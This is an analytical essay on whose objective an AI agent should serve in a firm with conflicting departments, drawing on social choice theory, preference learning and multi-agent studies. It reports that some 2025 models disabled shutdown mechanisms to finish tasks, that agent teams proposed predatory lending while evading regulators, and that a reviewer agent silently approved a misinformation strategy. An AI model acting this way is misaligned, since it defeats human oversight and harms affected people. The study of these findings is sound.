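Combining preferences by a rule requires collecting them, which is hard even when everyone is honest. In one part of Muses-Bench, the test of agents with several users, an agent schedules a meeting by asking each participant when they are free. Yang and colleagues found that the best of the 26 models they tested, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time. Its success rate was 85.2% when participants stated all their constraints at once and 75.0% when they revealed them gradually. A weaker model announced a consensus even though one participant had said the time did not suit them.

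Members may also have a reason to mislead the agent. In an *assistance game*, an agent helps a person whose preferences it has to infer, and the person gains by making those preferences clear. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different preferences, where this no longer holds. Suppose the agent averages the departments' preferred payment periods of 15, 30 and 60 days and gets 35. Sales, which prefers 60 days, can raise the average to 60 by claiming to want 135.

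The median, or middle value, removes this temptation because it is 30 days whether Sales asks for 60 or 135. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies a similar idea to training language models. It estimates each person's preferences separately and takes a median, so people have only a limited incentive to misreport.

A, B and C have no middle value to choose. Suppose the firm uses the Borda count, A is already in force, and ties go to the existing policy. If everyone is honest, the three options tie and A, Credit's last choice, stays in force. If Credit pretends to prefer C to B, C wins with 4 points to A's 3 and B's 2, and Credit gets its second choice instead of its last. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that when more than two outcomes are possible, any rule that does not rely on chance either rewards strategic behavior in some cases or lets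 one person dictate the outcome.

Fickinger and colleagues avoid the theorem by having the agent learn from work whose results people care about. The manufacturer's agent could watch which orders the sales manager accepts in the months before it takes over. A manager who turned away good customers to mislead it would lose the sales. In a simple vote among three people on three options, the share of preferences open to manipulation fell from a third to a ninth when the direct result of a person's own choice mattered as much as the agent's later action. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in an earlier version of the paper that the direct result matters less the more often the agent acts. The protection would therefore weaken as the manufacturer handed over more of the work.

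An organization could also use a *random dictatorship*, which draws one member by lot and follows that member's preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that nobody gains by lying under this rule. If the manufacturer drew a department every month, each policy would be in force about a third of the time in the long run, so the averages would match those of the equal rotation, which met all three aspiration levels. *Maximal lotteries*, a voting method that *Fair Agents* mentions as a proposal for alignment, would also give each policy a one-third chance here. But a planned rotation produces the same averages without the risk of several bad months in a row, and customers would find it easier to understand.

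### The vote inside preference training

Vendors already combine many people's preferences when they train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. The vendor fits a score *u* to each answer so as to predict these choices, usually by assuming that

probability of preferring X to Y = e^*u*(X) / (e^*u*(X) + e^*u*(Y))

and then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. The formula treats disagreement as random error around values that everyone shares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what happens when people actually want different things. They proved that, with unlimited data, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, here the average probability that an answer beats an alternative.

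In one hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on customers' comparisons between pairs of answers. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Most users gain slightly, while the students who depend on the grants lose a great deal. The comparisons record which answer each person preferred but not by how much.

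The same happens when raters apply different criteria, as the manufacturer's departments would. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained scoring models on comparisons, half of which judged helpfulness and half harmlessness, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time. The model trained on the pooled data did so 25.1% of the time, though nobody had decided that this was the right balance between the two goals.

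Suppose the manufacturer fine-tunes its agent on an equal number of comparisons from each department. A beats B in two-thirds of their comparisons and C in one-third, so it wins half the time on average. B and C do too, so all three policies get the same score. Under the standard formula that Halpern and colleagues give for the trained model, equal scores leave the model's existing tendencies among the three unchanged, so the vendor's earlier training breaks the tie. If Sales instead supplies half of the comparisons and the other two departments a quarter each, A wins 62.5% of the time, B 50% and C 37.5%. The department with the most time to rate answers therefore has the most influence.

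Some vendors first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that training then ranks answers by how many of these comparisons they win. Each of the manufacturer's policies wins one, so they tie again. Near-copies like policy E are a bigger problem for language models than for committees, because a model can easily produce many wordings of one answer, and the number of wordings can affect the scores.

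The Borda count has a merit for a coalition because it tends to favor widely acceptable options over ones that some members love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that it can also reject an option that would beat every other one head-to-head. A firm might choose this tradeoff deliberately, but a firm that merely collects ratings has adopted it without knowing.

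### Who gets a vote

Any rule needs a list of voters. Suppose the manufacturer has 30 employees, with 20 in Production and five each in Sales and Credit. C beats both alternatives easily if each employee gets one vote, but there is a cycle if each department gets one vote. Cyert and March's coalition also included shareholders and suppliers, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) warns that the most serious misalignment will arise where those affected by a system are not its shareholders. The amount of conflict also depends on the list. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures it as the probability that two randomly chosen members have incompatible goals, which is 1 for the three department heads and 0.52 for the 30 employees.

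Defenders can reply that every way of instructing an agent has to settle whose wishes count. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls this a governance choice that is not purely technical. A rule at least makes the choice explicit, and it can protect those who are outvoted. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximize a weighted sum while limiting how badly any person or group may do. With equal weights on the 0-to-1 scales, the manufacturer's agent would use policy C all the time, which is the worst result for Sales. If the firm also requires every department to average at least 0.4, the best plan is to use A 40% of the time and C 60%. Growth then averages 6.6%, bad debt 2.8% and schedule changes 3.2 a month, so all three departments reach their aspiration levels.

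It is less clear that department heads should be the voters. Each ranks the policies by the one figure the firm made them responsible for, and a successor would probably vote the same way. The result therefore depends partly on how the firm is divided into departments. If the firm split Production into two departments with the same ranking, C would win the Borda count with 5 points to A's 4 and B's 3, even though nothing about customers or the factory had changed. The firm could instead ask the managers which policy is best for the company as a whole. Their answers would then be judgments about a shared question, and combining judgments has its own difficulties.

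Many people would also deny that a firm should be run by vote. Few employees took their jobs expecting to vote on credit terms, and owners could lose their money if the vote goes badly. Defenders can reply that partners, members of cooperatives and company directors all vote on business decisions, and that a board would face the same cycle if three directors held the departments' rankings. A chief executive could also adopt a rule for routine cases and keep a veto.

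These replies justify using a rule when management has chosen the voters and the question is suited to a rule, such as setting a payment period when each department has a preferred number. They do not show that every member has a right to vote. For the choice among A, B and C, a rule that treats the departments alike can offer only a tie or a lottery. Somebody has to propose any further condition, such as the minimum of 0.4, and the departments have to accept it.

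## The case for agents that work without a single objective

A tie among policies A, B and C is a problem only for an agent that must identify a single best policy, and some researchers think it is a mistake to build agents that way. The manufacturer's staff took orders for years without deciding how many schedule changes a point of growth is worth, and these researchers think an AI agent should be able to do the same. Its designers would keep the departments' goals separate instead of merging them into one ranking, and give the agent some other way to decide what to do next.

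### Aiming for a range of results

Satisficing, the obvious model for agents without a single objective, does not rule out maximizing. Simon's satisficing managers stop at the first option that is good enough, but an agent told by the manufacturer to achieve growth of at least 5% could still choose policy A, which gives 12%.

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) replace an agent's objective function with an *aspiration set*, a set of acceptable combinations of results. The agent must act so that its expected results, meaning the averages over everything that chance might bring, fall inside this set. In one example, a shopper must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never adds its measures into a single score, and the measures need not be things anyone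 wants more of.

Before it acts, the agent calculates which combinations of results it can reach. It then looks for a few reference policies whose results surround a point in the aspiration set. With three measures it needs four such policies. At each step it does the following:

1. Pick one action freely from everything available, and one more action in the direction of each reference policy.
2. Work out what results to aim for after each of these actions.
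3. Choose among the actions at random, with probabilities that keep the expected results inside the aspiration set and make the freely picked action as likely as possible.
4. See what happens, and adjust the aim for the remaining steps.

A single decision about order terms shows roughly how the third step works. The departments' three aspiration levels define the aspiration set, and the agent can choose A, B or C. Suppose it freely picks B. B alone would cause nine schedule changes a month, so the agent balances it with C, which causes two. If the agent chooses B with probability *p*, the expected number of changes is 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is at most six when *p* is at most 4/7, or about 57%.

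| Freely picked policy | Probability of A / B / C | Expected growth | Expected bad debt | Expected schedule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% / 29% / 6% | 10.3% | 3.0% | 6.0 |
| B | 0% / 57% / 43% | 5.9% | 1.4% | 6.0 |
| C | 22% / 0% / 78% | 5.0% | 2.4% | 2.7 |

Every row meets all three levels, but Sales gets twice as much growth from the first row as from the last, so the departments will care how the agent chooses among them. Dima and colleagues would use that choice to make the agent safer. It could prefer actions whose results vary little, or stay close to a default policy learned from people who do similar work. They advise against maximizing any of these criteria and prefer some randomness, because a random acceptable action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. At the manufacturer, the default would probably be the terms its clerks have been granting, so past practice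 would influence the choice.

The fourth step matters when the agent acts repeatedly. Suppose it aims for 15 to 18 schedule changes over a quarter. If it uses B in the first month, six to nine changes remain for the other two. If it then uses C in the second month, four to seven remain for the third, and A fits because it makes five. The agent has rotated through the three policies without anyone complaining, just by keeping track of how many changes remained.

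Dima and colleagues prove that the method works whenever the aspiration set is achievable, but the proof assumes a finite environment in which no situation recurs. It also assumes that the agent knows the probability of every result, and no order-taking agent knows this about its customers. Reinforcement learning could supply the reference policies in messier settings, but the evidence so far comes from preliminary experiments with a single measure.

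The aspiration set can also limit the risk of a ruinous month if one of the measures is whether a particular event occurs. For example, the manufacturer could require that the probability of bad debt above 8% stay below 1%.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent can also keep the goals separate by having *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. If the manufacturer considered A and C equally good, it would have to prefer a version of A with bad debt of 3.9% instead of 4% to C. But Credit and Production still prefer C to the improved version, and Sales still prefers the improved version to C, so the firm still leaves the two unranked.

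Standard utility theory assumes complete preferences. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without this assumption, which he considered doubtful even as a standard of rationality. One of his theorems was false as stated, but his 1964 correction shows that it holds when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. The departments' three figures would qualify. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, later represented incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions instead of one. If each department *i* has its own function *uᵢ*, the firm considers policy X at least as good as policy Y only when

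*uᵢ*(X) ≥ *uᵢ*(Y) for every department *i*.

No two of the manufacturer's policies pass this test in either direction.

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) compares an agent with incomplete preferences, meaning it leaves some pairs of options unranked, to a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. He argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles. An agent bound by departments' vetoes would likewise accept a proposal only if no department objected.

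| Policy in force | Who vetoes a change to A | Who vetoes a change to B | Who vetoes a change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Sales, Production | Sales |
| B | Credit | – | Sales, Credit |
| C | Credit, Production | Production | – |

The agent therefore keeps whichever policy it starts with. Two firms with the same departments, customers and factory could run different policies indefinitely because they started with different ones. An outsider who inferred a hidden preference for A or C from their behavior would be wrong.

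Such an agent looks stubborn, but nobody can talk it into a sure loss. Suppose a consultant charges $1,000 for each change of policy. The firm that switched from A to B, B to C and back to A in response to complaints would pay $3,000 to end up where it started, which economists call a *money pump*. The agent with vetoes accepts a change only if no department's figure gets worse, so no figure can end up worse than at the start, however many changes it accepts. This answers the common argument that an agent without a single utility function must be open to exploitation.

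### Gains that vetoes prevent

The same caution makes the agent turn down good deals. Suppose a large retailer asks for open credit, which would add two points to growth and 0.3 points to bad debt, and Credit vetoes the request. The next week an insurer offers to cover risky invoices, which would cut bad debt by 0.8 points, but only if the manufacturer drops some customers. Sales vetoes the offer because losing those customers would lower growth by half a point. Together the two deals would have raised growth by 1.5 points and cut bad debt by half a point, with no effect on the factory.

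Wentworth later changed his mind because of losses like this. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, describes two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both. The second person therefore vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and the first vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If offers arrive at random, they do better by agreeing beforehand that each will sometimes give up a veto. If each does so with the right probability, they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

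Each such agreement fills a gap in the pair's joint preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the members of a committee have an incentive to keep making these agreements until the committee acts on a single utility function. The agreements resemble the side payments that executives use to hold a coalition together in Cyert and March's account. Firms have long made such deals without arriving at one objective, perhaps because the argument's conditions are hard to meet. The people involved must be able to commit themselves and must share the same expectations about which offers will come. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people with different expectations may find no probabilities that suit them both, although bets or insurance might then help.

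*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal reply, denies that avoiding these losses requires complete preferences. It proposes that an agent compare whole plans instead of single steps, and never follow a plan when a clearly better one was available. An agent that expected both the retailer and the insurer would see that refusing both is worse than accepting both, and could rule out refusing both without deciding how to weigh growth against bad debt. Another worry is that an agent's preferences will become complete by accident as it makes more choices. The paper proves that this does not happen when all the options are known from the start, and that it is limited when new options appear.

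But the proposed rule permits any plan that no other plan clearly beats. The agent could accept the retailer and refuse the insurer, because no plan is better for both Sales and Credit. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to add that no department may end up worse off than it is now, which leaves only the plan of accepting both. By itself, the rule permits A, B and C. The reply compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water and picks one arbitrarily. That does the mule no harm, but an agent that picks order terms arbitrarily gives one department what it wants and not the others.

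### Norms, roles and delegation contracts

Targets and vetoes need figures, but many of an agent's decisions involve things nobody has quantified. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, suggested in 2018 that AI designers learn from how people handle incomplete contracts, which do not say what to do in every situation. Practically all contracts are incomplete. If a firm pays someone to carry boxes across a room, that person will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract never mentions vases. Employer and employee share norms that fill the gap, and courts can fill it if the two disagree. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems will need some way to supply the missing terms from the norms of the people around them.

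In a related 2024 proposal, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences, and that those with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. At the manufacturer, the system's role is order clerk. A good clerk does not promise a delivery date the factory cannot meet, and warns the credit office about a customer who seems to be in trouble. Sales, Credit and Production can agree on these standards while still disagreeing about credit terms.

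Shared norms help least where the departments disagree. A sales manager may think a good clerk gives a new customer the benefit of the doubt, while a credit manager thinks a good clerk asks for references. An agent that decides this on its own has to side with one of them. The departments can avoid that only by writing down which decisions the agent may make and which it must leave to people.

Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, calls such a document a *delegation contract*. It is an internal record of what an agent may do in one particular workflow, and has no legal force. The record covers the agent's task, its access to the firm's systems, the evidence it needs before it acts, the conditions under which it must stop and ask, its degree of autonomy, and the events that trigger a review. There are three degrees of autonomy:

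- *Advisory*: the agent drafts or recommends, and a person acts.
- *Conditional automation*: the agent acts on its own in narrowly defined cases, after it has checked specified conditions.
- *Delegated execution*: the agent handles a whole class of routine cases without prior approval, while people monitor the results and can withdraw its authority.

Holmström's main example is an agent that answers customers' questions about bills. It may send a standard reply about an invoice's status when the accounts match, but may not waive a fee or change payment terms. It must stop if records contradict each other, a customer mentions hardship, or policies conflict. Giving the agent more autonomy requires a new decision, because success at one task is weak evidence about the next. Model updates, policy changes and unexpected incidents also lead to a new review.

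The manufacturer could write a contract that lets its agent accept prepaid orders in available delivery slots, since no department objects to those. The agent would refer any order that needs both open credit and a schedule change to a person. The manufacturer could then use the agent for undisputed orders without setting the weights.

However, Holmström designed delegation contracts for a different problem, which is that AI systems are good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar. The contract limits them to the tasks they can do. It makes one manager accountable for the workflow, while a senior executive approves the agent's autonomy. If that manager works in Sales, the contract may treat credit checks as an obstacle to minimize. A coalition would want all three departments to sign the contract, and to reopen it when their interests change as well as when the software does. Holmström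 argues from a worked example, so it is also unclear how often such contracts would prevent trouble in practice.

### One agent for each goal

The manufacturer could instead copy its own structure and deploy three agents, one for each department. The sales agent would propose terms, the credit agent would look for risks, and the production agent would check the schedule. Local rationality would then work among the agents much as it does among people, and no agent would need to pursue all three goals.

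The best evidence on dividing work among agents is discouraging. In the comparison discussed earlier, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran agent teams and single agents on the same model. They based ten consultancy scenarios on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. In each scenario, the client's request could tempt a consultant towards conduct that a regulator had alleged was illegal. The consultancy's agents acted as managers, specialists and interns. In two further tasks, agents acting as a project manager and several programmers built software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, although false stories attracted the most. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

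Another model scored the consultancy proposals on two rubrics, one for business value and one for ethics, the latter adapted from Anthropic's constitution. In the software tasks, the ethics scores depended on how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. All scores ran from 0 to 1. The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents for each of two Claude models from 2025.

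| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten scenarios) | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

In one scenario, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. According to a summary by Shen and colleagues, the single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory, and instead suggested programs to improve customers' finances. It scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and added a plan to minimize scrutiny by regulators. It scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

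The single agents' refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this accounts for only part of their lead over teams. On the original seven-point ethics scale, single agents led by 2.92 points, and by 2.27 when Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also scored the teams lower, at 0.38 against 0.72.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. When a manager divided the work, nobody passed on the ethical constraints, so an agent assigned to project revenues ignored everything else. Agents that did raise concerns could not stop the others from bypassing them. Review did not help much either. In one run of the news task, a programmer devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the inconsistency.

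These agents had different jobs but a common goal, and nobody had appointed any of them to defend a department. The experiment therefore does not show that a credit agent with orders to keep bad debt below 3% would give way to a sales agent, but it does indicate what the credit agent would need. The manufacturer would have to give it its own figure to check and make the software reject any order terms it had not approved, so that the sales agent could not avoid its review by ceasing to write to it. The manufacturer would also have to test whether the credit agent objects when it should, since the reviewers in the software team had the power to reject work and seldom used it.

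The gap also depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task but was as large as before in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini worked badly in teams because it had trouble with tasks such as sending emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 consultancies, with 3 to 16 agents and various hierarchies, and found that the structure made little difference. The proportion of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more, which gives some support to the idea of separate briefs.

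### Handing the conflict back

An agent can also decline to resolve a conflict and report it to the people who have it. For the order terms, it might report by how much each policy misses a level and which mixes meet all three. The departments would then have something more precise to argue about. This agent returns the question to the departments instead of asking the chief executive for a ruling. However, current models rarely point out such conflicts on their own.

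In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give a technical reason for building agents that can work without a single objective. They analyze assistance games in which the agent can act, do nothing or defer to a person. The agent is always willing to defer to a rational person, but it may stop deferring to one who makes mistakes unless it accounts for how unsure it is about what the person wants.

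A rational person with incomplete preferences can look irrational. Suppose the agent makes the chief executive choose between A and C, and she picks A on Monday and C on Thursday. An agent that assumes a complete ranking will treat one of these choices as an error, and may come to rely less on her judgment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually makes the same assumption, because raters cannot say that they are unable to compare two answers. Benavoli and colleagues want agents to learn from that response too.

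An agent that hands back a conflict also has to stop when people tell it to. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They propose giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority over finishing the task. Sales, Credit and Production could probably agree on that much, because it favors none of them.

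While the departments discuss the report, the agent needs terms to offer customers. The natural choice is to keep the current terms, but that gives the department that likes them little reason to finish the discussion quickly.

### Entrenchment, targets and competition

Vetoes make this problem worse. Each of the manufacturer's policies is some department's favorite, so the department that favors the current policy will veto any alternative, even a rotation that meets all three aspiration levels. If the firm happens to start with A, Credit must accept bad debt of 4% as long as Sales vetoes a change.

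The manufacturer can make the existing terms easier to change by letting a department veto a change only if its own figure would miss its target. No department could then block a plan that alternates equally between A and C, because the plan's averages meet all three targets. The manufacturer could also let the existing terms expire on a fixed date unless all three departments renew them, which would give the favored department a reason to negotiate.

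Both solutions make the levels more important, and somebody has to set them. Dima and colleagues acknowledge that their agent leaves trade-offs in the aspiration set instead of removing them. Tight levels can settle the conflict as completely as weights would, while loose ones leave most of it open. If Sales persuaded the firm to raise its growth level from 5% to about 10.3%, the most that the other two levels allow, only the mix in the first row of the earlier table would remain. Credit and Production would still get their levels but nothing beyond them. Defenders of targets can fairly reply that people find it easier to agree on a level than a weight, because each department can judge its own level from experience. If the levels are incompatible, the agent can report this instead of missing one of them without saying so.

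Competition might still favor firms whose agents maximize a single objective. A rival that always used policy A would increase its sales by 76% in five years, against 45% for a firm that rotated equally among the three policies. But if both firms earned 5% on their sales before unpaid invoices, the rival would keep 1% after them and the rotating firm 2.7%. By the fifth year the rotating firm would earn more than twice as much, even before counting the cost of schedule changes. A rival that maximized long-term profit with an accurate formula would be harder to beat. The more immediate danger is that firms will judge agents by whatever is easiest to measure. A client that looked only at the business scores of the proposals in Shen and colleagues' study would have hired the Opus 4.1 teams.

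Managers can also reintroduce maximization without changing the agent. If they raise the growth level after every good quarter and leave the other two levels alone, they will eventually reach 10.3% and the mix that an optimizer would have chosen within the same limits. To prevent this, Credit and Production would need a say in the growth level as well as their own.

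## Whether an organization has an intention for an agent to serve

The five views of what an agent should serve make different assumptions about whether the manufacturer, as a firm, has an objective. Advocates of explicit weights or a combining rule think it can have one once somebody constructs it, whereas the other three views do not require one. The agent's problem is to discover the firm's intention about its order terms if the firm already has one. Otherwise, the agent will not find one by reading files or questioning managers.

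### Can a company intend anything?

Cyert and March had a practical reason for denying that groups have goals. Gibbons quotes their view that a useful theory of how organizations decide is "exceedingly difficult to construct" if one insists on "internal goal consistency". An engineer who insists on one consistent objective for the manufacturer faces a similar difficulty.

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can have intentions of its own because it has what he called a *corporate internal decision structure*. This consists of an organization chart, which shows who decides what at which level, and rules for recognizing a decision as the company's, including its established policies. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), French held that such a structure lets us redescribe events as collective intentions. On this view,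 directors who vote for the same policy for different reasons still give the company an intention, as long as they follow the procedure and the result fits company policy.

The structure on paper often differs from how people actually decide. At the manufacturer, the rules may require the credit manager to approve every new account, while in practice a sales clerk telephones a friend in the credit office. This difference is a problem for French's view. If the official rules define the company's acts, a company whose charter forbids crime can never commit one, because any crime by its staff falls outside the rules. But if actual practice defines them, the rules no longer distinguish the company's decisions from whatever its employees happen to do.

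Other philosophers reject corporate intentions altogether. Shortly after the Second World War, during the debate over whether the German people as a whole bore responsibility for the war's atrocities, H. D. Lewis argued that only individuals act and answer for their actions. Manuel Velasquez wrote in 2003 that groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense. We may describe a group by analogy with a person, or we may be required, often by law, to treat it as though it had intentions.

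This objection matters a great deal for blame and punishment, but less for an AI agent, which only needs something to guide its choices. An as-if intention would be sufficient if it had enough content. But treating the manufacturer as a legal person does not determine how many schedule changes the agent should accept.

### Three managers vote on an order

A group can also contradict itself even when each of its members is consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that it can happen in any group that decides connected questions. They call it the *discursive dilemma*.

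Suppose the manufacturer accepts an order if and only if the customer is creditworthy and the factory has capacity. The three managers vote on a particular order.

| | Is the customer creditworthy? | Is there capacity? | Accept the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credit | No | Yes | No |
| Production | Yes | No | No |
| *Majority* | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager has applied the firm's rule correctly. By majority, the firm holds that the customer is creditworthy and that the firm has capacity, yet it declines an order that its own rule requires it to accept. This happens even though all three managers want to accept exactly those orders that pass both tests and disagree only about the facts.

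List and Pettit give a starker example, in which the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Of three employees, two think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work and two think they can bear the loss of pay. But each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three vote against the guard.

An agent that read the minutes of the manufacturer's meeting could justify accepting the order by applying the rule to the majority's judgments about credit and capacity, or justify declining it by following the majority's vote on the order itself. Two firms whose managers would vote the same way on every question can therefore make opposite decisions if one firm votes on credit and capacity and the other votes on the order.

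### Why changing the voting rule does not help

List and Pettit prove that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They look for a procedure that turns the members' judgments into a set of group judgments that is *complete* (it accepts every proposition or its negation), *consistent* (it never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts). They also want the procedure to meet three conditions:

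- *Universal domain*: it works for any combination of judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure can do all this, as the managers' votes show. Two managers accept "the customer is creditworthy", two accept "there is capacity", and two accept "they are not both true". Because the three propositions have equal support, anonymity and systematicity require the procedure to treat them the same way.

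If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because the first two together imply what the third denies. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that both tests are met. This implies that the customer is creditworthy, which the group has just rejected. Arrow's theorem is a similar result about preferences.

A group that wants to be consistent must therefore give something up. It can hope that discussion will align its members' views. Majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of people can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is at one end. If Credit persuaded Production that this customer was a bad risk, the managers could line up as Production, Credit, Sales. The majority would then decline the order because of the customer's credit, which is the view of the manager in the middle.

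The group can also give one person the authority to decide, either always or only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit think company directors implicitly have this role, though shareholders could revolt. Alternatively, the group can vote only on the reasons and deduce the decision from them. The manufacturer would then accept the order even though two of its three managers oppose it. This requires the members to agree on which propositions are the reasons. For example, a sales manager who was certain that the firm must take the order might start from that and conclude that the factory will have to find the capacity.

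Finally, the group can require very strong support before it adopts a judgment. With *k* propositions, requiring a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees that the group's judgments will not contradict each other. The manufacturer has three propositions, so it needs more than two-thirds, which for three managers means unanimity. The managers are not unanimous on any proposition about this order, so the firm has no view of it. List and Pettit warn that a group that could act only on such broad agreement would usually get nothing done.

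### Overriding the members

List and Pettit later developed this result into a theory of group agents. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, sets out the argument of their 2011 book. List and Pettit hold that a group can be a rational agent, but that on some matters its attitudes are then "not a systematic function of the attitudes of members". To stay consistent, the group must sometimes adopt a judgment that most or even all of its members reject, as in the example of the guard against electrocution.

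One way of doing this is a "straw vote". When the members notice that their majority judgments conflict, they vote on which one to revise. The manufacturer could revise its judgment on credit, its judgment on capacity or its decision to decline. The firm would then hold exactly the opinions of the Credit, Production or Sales manager, respectively.

Credit and Production could vote together to decline the order, but if each preferred its own reason, Sales would cast the deciding vote on the official reason. An agent would need to know that reason because it could offer the same customer credit next month if the factory was full, but not if the customer was a bad risk.

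Flanagan accepts the mathematics but draws the opposite conclusion, that the intentions of groups are not always rational. He argues that a group cannot tell us directly what it intends, as a person can, so we can identify its intention only through some rule, such as a majority vote, that connects it to the members' attitudes. Such rules sometimes produce contradictions. He points out that courts do not hold a further vote when their majority judgments conflict.

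A group can be incoherent even if each of its members is coherent. To become coherent, it needs a procedure for noticing and removing contradictions, and that procedure may cover only some of its business. The manufacturer may well have a coherent view of which customers are creditworthy, because one office applies the same tests to every account and corrects its own exceptions. But it may have no view on how unpaid invoices compare with schedule changes, because no office is responsible for deciding that.

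An organization's decisions can also become inconsistent over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and higher defense spending in June. In September, the party considers whether to cut other spending to keep both promises, and its members may vote against the cuts. An agent that collected the manufacturer's decisions over several years could likewise find that no order terms satisfy all of them.

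### One firm or several departments

AI researchers often treat an organization as a single agent without asking whether it is coherent enough to be one. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues the goals of whoever operates it, from *social alignment*, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. The paper applies both concepts to businesses. It first describes a business as an agent that makes a product to earn profits, but later treats a corporation as a group of workers, shareholders and suppliers, within which an AI system can be socially misaligned.

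Suppose the sales department runs an agent that applies policy A. If Sales is the operator, the agent is directly aligned, and the unpaid invoices and schedule changes are harms it imposes on other departments. If the manufacturer is the operator, the agent behaves the same way, but those harms are internal to the operator and count against direct alignment only if they violate one of its goals. Calling the manufacturer the operator makes a conflict between departments look like a detail of what one party wants.

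Korinek and Balwit also propose a weaker standard for groups that disagree. Members usually agree on how to rank some of the options, and a system counts as aligned with the group as long as it never contradicts those rankings. An agent that offered policy D, with its 20% bad debt, would fail this test, because no department prefers D to A. But the standard doesn't determine how an agent should choose among A, B and C. It also becomes less informative as groups grow, because larger groups tend to agree on less.

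Some engineering proposals are less cautious. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares companies with systems of AI agents and lists a company's goals as "Determined by management". *Context Engineering* (2026) recommends "intent engineering", or encoding a company's goals, priorities and trade-off hierarchies into the infrastructure its agents run on. It warns that agents will otherwise optimize a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the real goal. This is good advice for a company that has an intention but has not written it down. At the manufacturer, the engineers would find no trade-off hierarchy to encode, and would have to get the departments to agree on one or invent it themselves.

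### Six meanings of "intended objective"

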